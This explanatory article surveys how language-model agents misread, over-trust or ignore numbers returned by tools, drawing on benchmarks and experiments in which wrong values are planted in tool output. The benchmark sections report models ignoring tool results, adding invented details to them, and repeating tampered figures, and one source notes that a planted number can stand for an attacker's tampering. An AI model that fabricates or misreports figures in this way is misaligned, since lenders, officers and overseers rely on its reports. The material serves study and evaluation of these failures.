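# How language models fail when they reason over numbers returned by tools

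## How a number gets from a tool to a decision

A language model is a program that computes what text is likely to come next. By itself it has no access to this morning's share prices or a company's accounts, so developers connect it to tools, ordinary programs such as databases, calculators, search engines and sensor feeds. A model that works through a task by calling tools and acting on the results is called an agent. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents go wrong, lists financial analysis and scientific research among the fields that use them. In both fields, much of the information that tools return is numerical.

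A tool may return a wrong number that the agent passes on, or a correct number that the agent misstates or ignores.

### From the call to the action

Suppose a lender uses an agent to review credit lines. The lender has told it to put a line on hold if the borrower made a loss in the latest quarter, and to renew it otherwise. The agent is reviewing Brindle Foods, an invented company, and needs its net margin, which is profit after all costs as a share of revenue.

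The agent starts by writing a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments. It does not run the query. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the lender's own software does that and sends back the result, and the model sees neither the code nor the database, only a description of the tool and whatever text comes back. That text is the tool return. Here it is:

```
{"company": "Brindle Foods",
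 "net_margin": {"2026-Q2": 0.021, "2026-Q3": -0.043}}
```

Brindle Foods lost 4.3 cents on every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, after earning 2.1 cents on the dollar in the second.

A number that has a type and a column in a database becomes a string of characters in a tool return. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, recommends returning a string in any format and adds that the model "will interpret that string as needed". The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, allows structured results but advises servers to send the same data as plain text too, so that older software can use it. Quantities written out in this way, whether as JSON, a table or a sentence, are called verbalized data.

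Some information gets lost when a tool writes out a number. The Brindle return doesn't indicate that the margin is a fraction rather than a percentage. Similarly, in an example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model asks for the weather in Celsius and the tool returns "15 degrees", so the scale appears only in the request.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a mode that partly avoids this problem. The model writes a short program that collects several tool results and summarizes them before the model reads anything. In the guide's example, the program compares 42 units in stock with 31 on order and returns a shortage of 0. The program does the subtraction, but the model still chooses which fields to subtract and still receives the result as a string.

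Before the model can process a tool's output, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, short pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Model families cut numbers differently. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) measured token counts for two Claude models, and these also fit groups of three, counted from the left. In an example from *Benford's Curse* (2025), a tokenizer that groups digits from the left cuts 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828, 1, a decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. The first token, 271, represents 2,710,000 only because four more digits follow it before the decimal point.

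Brindle's margin is short, so splitting it into tokens does less harm. Its digits become either 0, a point and 043, or 0, a point, 0, 4 and 3. The minus sign, which marks the margin as a loss rather than a profit, is in an earlier token. Each token then enters the model as a list of learned numbers that, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, has no built-in link to the value the token denotes. Finding out how well a model recovers the magnitude in later layers requires measurements inside the model.

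Next the model reasons, often in a written trace. It has to pick the third quarter, recognize that -0.043 and -4.3% are the same quantity, and apply the lender's rule. Written reasoning helps with some of these tasks more than others. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 with minimal and with extended reasoning. Extended reasoning raised overall accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers of unfamiliar length, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers of familiar length. For the unfamiliar lengths, the gain was about 29 points on tasks that need a calculation and only 9 on tasks such as comparing values or converting formats. Ni's explanation is that written reasoning gives the model somewhere to keep intermediate results, but cannot change the form in which it received the digits.

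Finally, the agent reports to the loan officer that Brindle Foods ran at a net margin of -4.3% in the third quarter, and places the hold with a second tool call. The officer sees that sentence but probably not the JSON. The figure also stays in the agent's context, because in the loop that Anthropic describes, each new request includes the earlier conversation and its tool returns. In Lin and colleagues' formal version of this point, an agent cannot observe the world directly, so it keeps a "belief state" that each observation updates and each later plan depends on. If the agent then drafts a letter to the borrower or a summary for the risk committee, it will base that document on whatever it took the margin to be.

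### Misreading, over-trust and under-use

Misreading means citing the wrong value, row, column, unit or period from correct data, or leaving out values the task needs. The agent might take the second-quarter figure, report a margin of 2.1% and renew the line. Or it might move the decimal point one place instead of two and report -0.43%. On revenue of $200 million, it would then report a loss of $860,000 instead of $8.6 million. The lender's rule depends only on the sign, so the agent would still place the hold, and checking only the action would not reveal the error.

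Poor formatting makes this failure more likely. Datalayer's *Results*, a documentation page for software that connects agents to Jupyter notebooks, describes how one of the software's tools used to return a table with tabs between the columns. When the columns moved, the agent read a different column and continued without an error.

Over-trust means giving a tool's number more weight than its reliability deserves. Suppose the feed is wrong this time. The true margin is still -0.043, but the sign was flipped upstream, and the tool returns 0.043 for the third quarter. The agent reports a profit of 4.3% and renews the line. Whether this is over-trust depends on what other evidence the agent had. If it had already opened a press release in which Brindle Foods warned of a quarterly loss, it should have doubted the feed, and accepting the number without question was over-trust. Without such a warning,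 the agent is hard to blame, since a margin of 4.3% looks ordinary.

The flipped sign is a silent error, a wrong tool return that arrives in normal form with no error message. The idea goes back to *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave models a deliberately broken calculator that might return 21, 205 or -25 instead of 25. The error checks in tool protocols don't catch the flipped sign. The Model Context Protocol provides a flag for failures such as an unavailable service or an invalid date, but here the server detects no failure to flag. A server can also publish a schema that its results must match, but 0.043 and -0.043 are both valid numbers.

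Sun and colleagues count a silent error as critical only when the deviation is large enough to make the outcome of the task worse. A return of -0.041 would also be wrong, but the lender would lose nothing.

Under-use is the opposite failure. The model gives a tool's number less weight than its reliability deserves, usually because it favours the prior, which is the answer it would give from training alone. If Brindle Foods earned about 2% in every quarter that the training text covers, the prior is a small profit. An agent that receives the correct -0.043, assumes the minus sign is a typing error and reports a small profit has under-used the tool's number. When the two disagree, the prior is at a disadvantage and may simply be out of date, because developers add tools largely to fetch information that training could not supply, such as current prices.

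Different failures can produce the same wrong report. An agent that reports a profit of about 2% may have read the second-quarter figure, or it may have read the right figure and treated it as wrong. A report of +4.3% may come from a feed with the sign flipped, or from a correct feed whose minus sign the agent dropped. These failures need different remedies, since a clearer table won't help an agent that treats the correct figure as wrong, but the final answer alone is often not enough to identify which failure occurred.

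### How much weight a tool's number deserves

Over-trust and under-use both presuppose a right amount of trust. Statistics supplies one for a simple case. Suppose an agent has its own estimate of some quantity and a tool returns another. The two estimates are independent, neither leans high or low on average, and the errors of both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The best combined estimate is then a weighted average, and the weight on the tool is

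$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, the typical size of the error, and its square is the variance. The less certain the prior, the more the tool counts.

The formula gives the weight that minimizes the variance of the combined estimate. With weight $w$ on the tool, that variance is $(1-w)^2\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2 + w^2\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the expression above. If the errors are normal, the same weighted average is also the value that makes the observed data most probable. *Data analysis recipes* (2010), a guide to fitting models to measurements, includes this result as an exercise.

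Suppose an agent's estimate is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the tool returns 140 with a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the weight on the tool is 400/500 = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 132. An agent that ends at 140 over-trusts the tool by giving it a weight of 1, while one that ends at 104 under-uses it by giving it a weight of 0.1.

Copying the tool is a much smaller mistake than stopping at 104. The ideal combination has a standard deviation of about 8.9. Copying the tool gives 10, while stopping at 104 gives about 18, which is hardly better than not calling the tool at all. So an agent that copies the tool does fairly well when the tool is as accurate as its stated error implies, and the serious harm from over-trust comes when the stated error is wrong.

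Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine language models against this formula in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. They asked the models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, fitted the weight each model gave to its prior, and checked whether that weight rose when they made the input less reliable, for example by blurring the image. More accurate models mostly followed the formula more closely. GPT-5 Mini was an exception, since it was perfectly accurate on text but combined text and image inefficiently. Accuracy on clean data and the ability to weigh uncertain data well therefore seem to be separate abilities.

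### When the tool may be broken

The weight does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are. If the tool had returned 1,400, the formula would still give it a weight of 0.8 and produce an estimate of 1,140. Anyone who expected about 100 would instead suspect a misplaced decimal point, because broken tools do return such values and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 essentially never produce them.

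The standard repair is to admit a second possibility. *Data analysis recipes* adds a prior probability that any given data point is simply bad, along with a much wider distribution for the bad points. To see the effect, let the tool be broken 5% of the time, and let a broken tool return values that have nothing to do with the truth, scattered around 100 with a standard deviation of 500. Bayes' rule then gives:

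| Tool returns | Simple formula | Probability that the tool is broken | Estimate allowing for a broken tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 132 | 1% | 132 |
| 170 | 156 | 24% | 143 |
| 200 | 180 | 98% | 102 |
| 1,400 | 1,140 | nearly 100% | 100 |

A return of 140 lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to 1%. Above 140, larger returns soon start to move the estimate less. The exact figures depend on the 5% and the 500, which I picked for illustration, but the reversal is general. People show it too. When Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, had 19 volunteers locate a flash and a beep, the flash pulled the apparent position of the beep towards it, and the pull weakened as the distance between them grew.

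An implausible value should therefore lower trust in the tool itself. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one gives either answer with equal probability. In the Brindle Foods example, the agent is 90% sure of a profit and 80% sure that the feed is reliable, and the feed returns a loss. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a loss rises from 10% to 50%, and the probability that the feed is reliable falls from 80% to 44%. A second model in the paper allows for sources that are systematically wrong, such as a feed that always flips the sign. An agent that knew of this fault could learn as much from the feed as from a correct one.

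A surprising but correct number looks just like a faulty one. Brindle's loss, for example, was real. An agent at 50% should not report a profit or present a loss as settled fact; it should look further. One instruction for agents in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) asks for roughly that: when a search result conflicts with prior knowledge, send one differently framed query aimed at another source. A longer record also helps, though an agent that calls a feed only once doesn't have one. At KSTAR, a South Korean fusion experiment, software computes the probability that each instrument channel's reading is an outlier, and *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (2026) recommends watching for channels that keep scoring high over many moments in time.

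To study how agents use numbers returned by tools, researchers have run tests with known answers, altered or removed the data in experiments, and taken measurements inside the models. Others have read the traces of working agents or tried out checks by people and programs. Researchers can use a test with known answers to measure how often an agent reports a loss as a profit, but they usually need to alter the tool's output or examine the model's internals to tell whether the agent picked the wrong row or discarded the right one.

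## Tests with known answers: how often models misread tables and API responses

The simplest way to measure misreading is to give a model correct data, ask a question whose answer the tester already knows, and check the reply. Suppose the lender's agent receives four quarters of accounts for Brindle Foods, the invented borrower, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Net profit |
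|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-Q4 | 210 | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| 2026-Q1 | 190 | 3.8 | -1.9 |
| 2026-Q2 | 200 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| 2026-Q3 | 200 | 1.6 | -8.6 |

The agent has to calculate the net margin for the third quarter of 2026, which is -8.6/200, or -4.3%. If it reads the column to the left by mistake, it divides 1.6 by 200 and reports a profit of 0.8%. The division is correct, and 1.6 is a real figure for the same company and quarter, so the answer looks ordinary.

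Omitting a row can cause a similar error in a total. Net profit over the four quarters is 5.4 - 1.9 + 4.2 - 8.6 = -0.9, a loss of $0.9 million. An agent that skips the first quarter of 2026 gets 5.4 + 4.2 - 8.6 = 1.0 and reports a profit of $1 million.

A test that scores only final answers doesn't catch misreadings that happen to produce the correct answer. For example, when asked which quarter had the lowest net profit, an agent that reads the operating column by mistake still correctly answers the third quarter of 2026. So does an agent that skips the first-quarter row.

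### Data referencing errors

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, looked for what they call data referencing errors in the text that models write on the way to an answer. They count two types. An incorrect citation is a value, row or column that doesn't match the table. For example, one model gave "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)" as the name of an award, but the phrase came from the Organization column, and the entry under Award was Best Supporting Actress. Omitted information is part of the table that the task requires but the response leaves out. For example, one model set out to list every row and missed the one for October 23.

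Reading thousands of long responses by hand would have been too slow, so the researchers used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a judge. The judge missed errors when it didn't have the correct answer. In one test, a model was asked which country won the most silver medals. It misread the Soviet Union's 7 gold medals as silvers and answered "the Soviet Union". The judge approved every figure. When given the correct answer, Sweden with 4, the judge rechecked the table and found the error. The researchers therefore gave it the correct answer every time. Three annotators then checked 100 of its judgments and on average found 92.67% of them correct.

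Comparing a response with the true answer can reveal a mistake only when the response's answer is wrong, so the judge probably still misses some mistakes in responses with correct answers. The judge can also flag mistakes that aren't there, and these false alarms matter most for models with low error rates.

The team used five datasets. WTQ has questions about Wikipedia tables, TableBench has fact checks and numerical questions, and FinQA has questions about company finances. SciTab asks whether a claim about a scientific table is true, and ToTTo asks for a written description of a table. The models had between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. (That range seems to count Meta's Llama4-Scout by the 17 billion it uses at a time.) These are some of the results, published in June 2026 for models from 2025:

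| Model | Dataset | Responses with an error | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WTQ | 14.04% | 77.14% | 46.89% |
| Qwen3-8B | TableBench | 10.55% | 77.48% | 13.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | FinQA | 33.57% | 63.21% | 56.88% |
| Qwen3-8B | SciTab | 14.06% | 77.53% | 65.57% |
| Qwen3-8B | ToTTo | 18.45% | not scored | not scored |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WTQ | 35.52% | 57.76% | 32.99% |
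| gpt-oss-20b | WTQ | 5.71% | 78.38% | 38.31% |
| Llama4-Scout | WTQ | 46.48% | 55.71% | 30.66% |

FinQA is the dataset closest to the lender's work, and there a third of Qwen3-8B's responses contained an error.

Accuracy and careful citation don't always improve together. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions. The training raised accuracy on WTQ from 43.32% to 76.10%, but the share of responses with a citation error also rose, from 17.56% to 19.29%. Part of that increase may come from the metric, which counts any response with at least one error, so a model that writes out more of the table has more chances to make one.

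### Right answers from wrong figures

On the 4,344 questions in WTQ, Qwen3-8B made a data referencing error in about 610 of its responses, and 286 of those (46.89%) still ended in the correct answer.

When a response contains a misread number but still reaches the right answer, it is usually because the error didn't affect the answer. In a SciTab example, Qwen3-8B copied a score of 0.714 as 0.704 and then compared it with 0.763, which is larger than both. SciTab's answers are also just true or false, so even a badly confused response has a fair chance of being right. And because an error anywhere in the response counts, one that the model later corrects would count too.

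For an agent, the wrong figure can still do harm, because it stays in the context for later steps.

The figures also suggest that data referencing errors explain only part of the overall failure. Qwen3-8B gave about 993 wrong answers on WTQ, and the judge found a data referencing error in about 324 of them, or one third. Yang and colleagues caution that even in those answers, the error may not have caused the wrong result.

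### Why telling the model to be careful barely helped

When the researchers added an instruction to use only the table and "not omit, miscite, or fabricate information", Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 12.50%, and its accuracy rose by less than half a point.

Yang and colleagues did not establish why, but their other results suggest an explanation. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It wrote out only 19 rows, leaving out the sixteenth, and counted 16 first places instead of 17. It recounted more than once, at one point numbering the rows from zero, but left out the same row every time. The model seems to have checked its own list instead of the table, and telling it to be careful can't do much to prevent that.

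In a small preliminary trial, the team increased the model's attention to the table (the weight it gives that part of its input) just before it cited a value. This reduced later errors, but the team did not test the method at scale.

Trying again often helps, since a model can give an error-free response to a question it has just misread. The researchers used the judge as a critic, and whenever it found an error in a passage, the model rewrote the passage, up to eight times. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on WTQ rose from 77.14% to 78.94%. The largest gain was for a weaker model, Distill-Qwen-7B, whose accuracy on TableBench rose from 54.77% to 66.73%.

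That critic had the true answers, which nobody has when an agent is doing real work, so the team also trained a critic with 4 billion parameters that works without them. They tested it on 3,600 passages, half of which contained errors. Training raised its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of errors it caught, from 69.51% to 78.16%.

With this critic, the share of Qwen3-8B's WTQ responses that contained an error fell from 14.04% to 10.08%, and accuracy rose to 78.25%. For Distill-Qwen-7B, the error rate on WTQ fell from 46.04% to 30.59%, and accuracy rose from 49.47% to 54.01%. The critic was trained on Wikipedia tables and helped only modestly on the financial tables in FinQA, where Qwen3-8B did worst. The model's error rate there fell from 33.57% to 31.21%, and its accuracy rose by a quarter of a percentage point.

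### Reading a JSON return or writing code for it

Tool outputs are often messier than these tables. A hotel-booking service may return tens of thousands of characters of nested JSON, with several fields that look like a room's name.

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, collected API responses from six web services and wrote three kinds of questions about them, 1,298 in total. Extraction questions require a single value, such as a room's area. Filtering questions require every entry that meets a condition, such as all hotels with free parking. Aggregation questions require combining entries, for instance by counting the shoes that come in black.

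Each of 15 models answered in two ways. In direct reading, the model received the JSON and wrote the answer. In the code condition, it received the same JSON and wrote a Python function, which the researchers ran. They repeated both with a schema, a description of the fields and their types. These are the shares of correct answers with the schema, from October 2025:

| Model | Method | Extraction | Filtering | Aggregation |
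|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct reading | 90.5% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | Code | 79.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct reading | 95.7% | 44.7% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Code | 78.8% | 64.2% | 78.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Direct reading | 31.6% | 0.0% | 55.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Code | 86.4% | 67.5% | 96.6% |

Code did better than direct reading on filtering and aggregation for all 15 models. A program goes through every item in a list and compares each price with 112.89 exactly. On extraction, direct reading did better for 8 of the 15, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A model reading the response directly only has to find the value and copy it, whereas a model writing code must anticipate how the service stores it. For example, one service stored prices as text beginning with "USD", which breaks code written to handle numbers.

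The zero for gpt-oss-120b probably reflects the rules of the test more than the model's ability to read hotel lists. The model can write code to filter a hotel list 67.5% of the time, so it can surely read some hotel lists. The researchers cut off every reply at 1,000 tokens and required the answer to match the expected one, apart from details such as spacing and order. A model that thinks in writing before it answers could easily exceed the limit and fail to match the expected answer.

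In a second experiment, Kate and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and accepted any reply that contained the right answer. Direct reading then beat code on filtering for 8 of 15 models and on aggregation for 10. The scoring rule favours long replies, so this comparison probably overstates how well direct reading does. Still, the advantage of code is smaller than the table suggests when a model can reason step by step.

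Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. *SciTrek* (Li, Gurung and colleagues, 2025) is a set of questions about collections of scientific articles. In one version, models see only short database tables of titles, authors and references. On the smallest collections, which have about four articles each, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 29.8% of questions correctly without written reasoning, and its reasoning version answered 92.3%. A model that wrote a database query and had the software run it scored 90.6%, so a reasoning model can be about as accurate as code on a small table.

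With about 46 articles per collection, the query method still scored 87.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model at reading the articles directly, fell from 95.2% to 72.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.7% to 31.5%. Both models date from 2025. People also make mistakes on this task, and at least two of three crowdworkers agreed with the computed answer on 83.3% of a 120-question sample.

Models that read JSON directly also become less accurate as it gets longer. When Kate and colleagues enlarged the returns from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. Most models also did better when the relevant record was near the end. In another test, the researchers cut each return down to the parts needed for the answer, about a twelfth of the original length, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. The trimming relied on knowing the answer, so no real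 agent could trim its data that well, but the gain suggests how much of the difficulty comes from irrelevant material.

The team also sorted 50 failures by hand. A common failure was a row slip in nested data, where the model read the right field from the wrong record. For example, it gave the area of a different type of room. Another example involved a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. Flight 1406 went only as far as Helsinki, but when asked where it landed, a model gave the airport code for Stockholm.

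At least one toolkit for building agents now includes the code method. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes a component that has the model write a short Python function to parse each large JSON response, so only the extracted answer reaches the agent.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested a related idea on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The models wrote code to make their tool calls. In results from August 2026, 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code as with ordinary JSON calls, and the three exceptions were older GPT models. On tasks that needed 12 or more calls in sequence, code was ahead by 18.8 points. This tests calling tools more than reading what they return, but it suggests that newer models have little trouble with the programming.

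### The same data in a different form

Code needs predictable structure to find values, such as a column name or a field that always contains a number. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) tested what happens when some of that structure is missing by taking ordinary tables and rewriting the values in some columns as sentences. In the Brindle table, the result might be a single text column with entries such as "Revenue was $200 million and net profit was $4.2 million." The information is the same, but there is no longer a net profit column to add up.

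Their benchmark, RePairTQA, asks the same questions about both versions. The averages below date from September 2025:

| Method | Original table | Table with sentences | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct reading | 45.37% | 41.93% | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct reading | 52.07% | 50.78% | 1.29 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct reading | 38.20% | 36.70% | 1.50 |
| Model-written database query | 69.14% | 38.65% | 30.49 |
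| XiYan, a more elaborate query system | 69.55% | 24.08% | 45.47 |
| Weaver, a mixture of queries and reading | 62.19% | 57.70% | 4.49 |

Rewriting the tables hardly affects the accuracy of direct reading, which is already low. GPT-4o got only 28.9% right on original tables of 100 rows or more. Query methods are much more accurate on the original tables, but their accuracy drops sharply on the rewritten ones. For example, when asked for the ten suppliers with the largest account balances, they answered correctly on the original table. On the rewritten one, they returned wrong results or failed because the column they queried no longer existed. A developer who wants to rely on code should therefore make sure that tools return clean, labelled fields.

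*From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) describes a later system that recovers the hidden structure before it runs a query. The system scored 77% on questions that span several long tables, compared with 50% for direct reading.

Changing only the markup is a much milder test. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the WTQ tables in three formats, 14.04% of its responses contained an error with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with CSV. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) presented the same tables as HTML, LaTeX and Markdown. Qwen3-30B's accuracy ranged from 46.57% with Markdown to 51.14% with HTML. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, each model's three scores were within one point of each other. For stronger models, the choice between Markdown and HTML therefore seems to matter little, but whether the numbers have their own columns can matter a great deal.

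### Skipping the tool or ignoring its result

In all these tests, the model or the program it wrote already had the data, but an agent must first decide to call the tool. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests both that decision and how the model uses the result, with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Of these, 750 require a tool. The tool returns an invented value that differs from what a model would probably remember, so Soni can tell which value the model used in its answer. (A later section covers experiments on such contradictions.) The other 250 are general questions that need no tool, such as how dollar-cost averaging works.

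Soni counts four failures. A tool-skip means that the model made no valid call. A result-ignore means that it called the tool but didn't use the value. Output-fabrication means that it added invented details to what the tool returned. Unnecessary tool use means that it called a tool for a general question. A fixed set of rules and two language models each labelled every run, and the majority decided. Here are 6 of the 19 models, as of July 2026:

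| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33% | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
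| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Grok-4.3 had the best rate of clean tool use, 86.33%. In most of the remaining cases, it never called the tool. When it did call the tool, it ignored the result about 2% of the time.

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini have nearly the same overall score, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored results eight times as often. That difference matters to anyone who must rely on an agent's figures. A monitor can easily spot a missing call in the log, but to spot an ignored result it has to compare the answer with what the tool returned.

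Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Across 17 models, leaving out the two Llamas, the median rate was 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models remember plausible values for share prices and market capitalizations, and that these compete with the values the tool returns. The 12.24% is probably too high because it comes from the fixed rules alone, which mark some faithful paraphrases as failures.

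In another respect the test is lenient, because the finance prompt tells the model that "the tool return is ground truth" and that it must never substitute a remembered value. The model still ignored some results despite this instruction, and an agent without it might do worse.

### Stronger models, and the question of causes

Nobody appears to have repeated Yang and colleagues' count on a frontier model. The low rate for gpt-oss-20b gives some reason to expect fewer slips from stronger models, but the 2026 tests that include such models measure only whether the final answer or the whole task was right.

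In June 2026, GPT-5.2 answered about 58% of TABVERSE questions correctly from text tables, and Gemini 3 Flash about 65%. These scores are misleadingly low because Ahsan and colleagues built half of the test from questions that the same two models had mostly got wrong when shown the tables as images. The scores are useful for comparing formats, but they can't be used to estimate how often either model misreads an ordinary table.

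The other tests use images or documents. *WildTableBench* (2026) asks questions about pictures of real tables. In May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.9% correctly, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%. *GDP.pdf* (2026) sets professional tasks using PDFs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8 on its leaderboard, whose first results date from July 2026. The most common error was reading the wrong cell, row or column, mostly in tables with merged cells or stacked headers. Much stronger models therefore still misread columns, at least on difficult layouts. An agent that receives tidy JSON has an easier task, so these scores don't measure its error rate.

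Even a precise error rate seldom reveals why a model failed. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (October 2026) shows that a drop in accuracy can be misleading. It is about agents that run PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator that produces reports of up to 846,800 characters. Earlier work found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered less accurately when they received a table of contents for the report instead of the full text. The natural explanation is that the models got lost in a long document.

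The researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had requested and searched every tool result they had received. The agents had computed the correct value about as often with the table of contents as with the full text, but with the table of contents they gave it as their answer less often, and many had skipped the report. When the researchers added an instruction that named the report as authoritative, the agents stopped skipping it and GPT-5.2 returned to its former accuracy.

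## Experiments that plant a wrong number in the tool's return

In nearly all the tests so far, the tool returned correct data and any error was the model's. To study over-trust, researchers let an agent call a tool, change the returned number before the agent sees it, and check whether the wrong number ends up in the answer. For Brindle Foods, they might flip the sign of the third-quarter margin.

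If an agent answers correctly when the tool returns the true number but repeats the planted number when the tool returns that instead, the planted number caused the mistake. These experiments can't show how often real tools return wrong numbers, because the researchers choose how often to plant one. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) notes that a planted number can represent an attacker's tampering as well as a software fault.

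### The broken calculator of 2024

In an early experiment, Sun and colleagues simulated a broken calculator by generating 300 equations such as 9 × (20 + 7) and including a wrong result for each in the prompt. The five models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, could do much of this arithmetic unaided. When given the wrong result, their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best score without a calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it.

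A short warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" helped the weaker models most. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step, but raised GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

The models were better at spotting a wrong result than at correcting it. Without a warning or written reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered only 23% of the equations correctly. When the researchers mixed in 300 correct results and asked only whether to accept or reject each one, it judged 79% correctly (guessing would get 50%). Rejections depended more on how different the wrong number looked as text than on how far off it was. All five models caught far fewer errors when the true answer was above a million.

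### A code executor that alters every number

These models are long out of date, and they only read a number in a prompt. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, published in September 2026, a team at Seoul National University tested 14 newer models that made real tool calls. The tool, a code executor, ran Python code that the model wrote and returned whatever the code printed. The team set 300 problems, 50 each in addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers, and asked for answers to three decimal places.

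The executor ran the code properly. The researchers' software then changed every number $o$ in the output to

$$o' = s \times o \times r \quad \text{or} \quad o' = s \times o \div r, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $p$ sets the size of the error and $s$ is either 1, which keeps the sign, or -1, which reverses it. For small errors, $p$ lay between 1 and 100, so the result was off by a factor of at most 2. For large errors, it lay between 101 and 10,000, which gives factors from about 2 to 101. The researchers balanced the four combinations of larger or smaller and kept or reversed sign, with 75 problems for each.

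One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If $p$ is 20, then $r$ is 1.2 and the tool returns 8.456 or 5.872. If $p$ is 400, then $r$ is 5 and the tool returns 35.234 or 1.409. Any of these values may also have a minus sign. A rough check would rule them all out, because 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610, so the answer has to be slightly more than 7.

Running the code again returned the same wrong number because the factor stayed fixed for each problem. An agent could still have easily exposed the fault by printing the number 1, which would have returned 1.2.

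On average, models adopted the wrong number in 35.5% of runs with small errors and 24.5% with large ones. The override rate counts only problems that the model had solved without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption, small errors | Adoption, large errors | Override, small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 54.7% | 60.2% |
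| gpt-oss-120b | 89.3% | 58.0% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 40.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 87.6% | 39.4% | 30.9% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Mean of all 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

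The four GPT models solve roughly nine in ten problems without the tool. When the tool returned a wrong number for a problem they could solve, they gave that number as their answer 49.1% to 60.2% of the time. Skill at arithmetic doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano are about equally good without the tool, but GPT-5.4 Nano adopted wrong numbers seven times as often.

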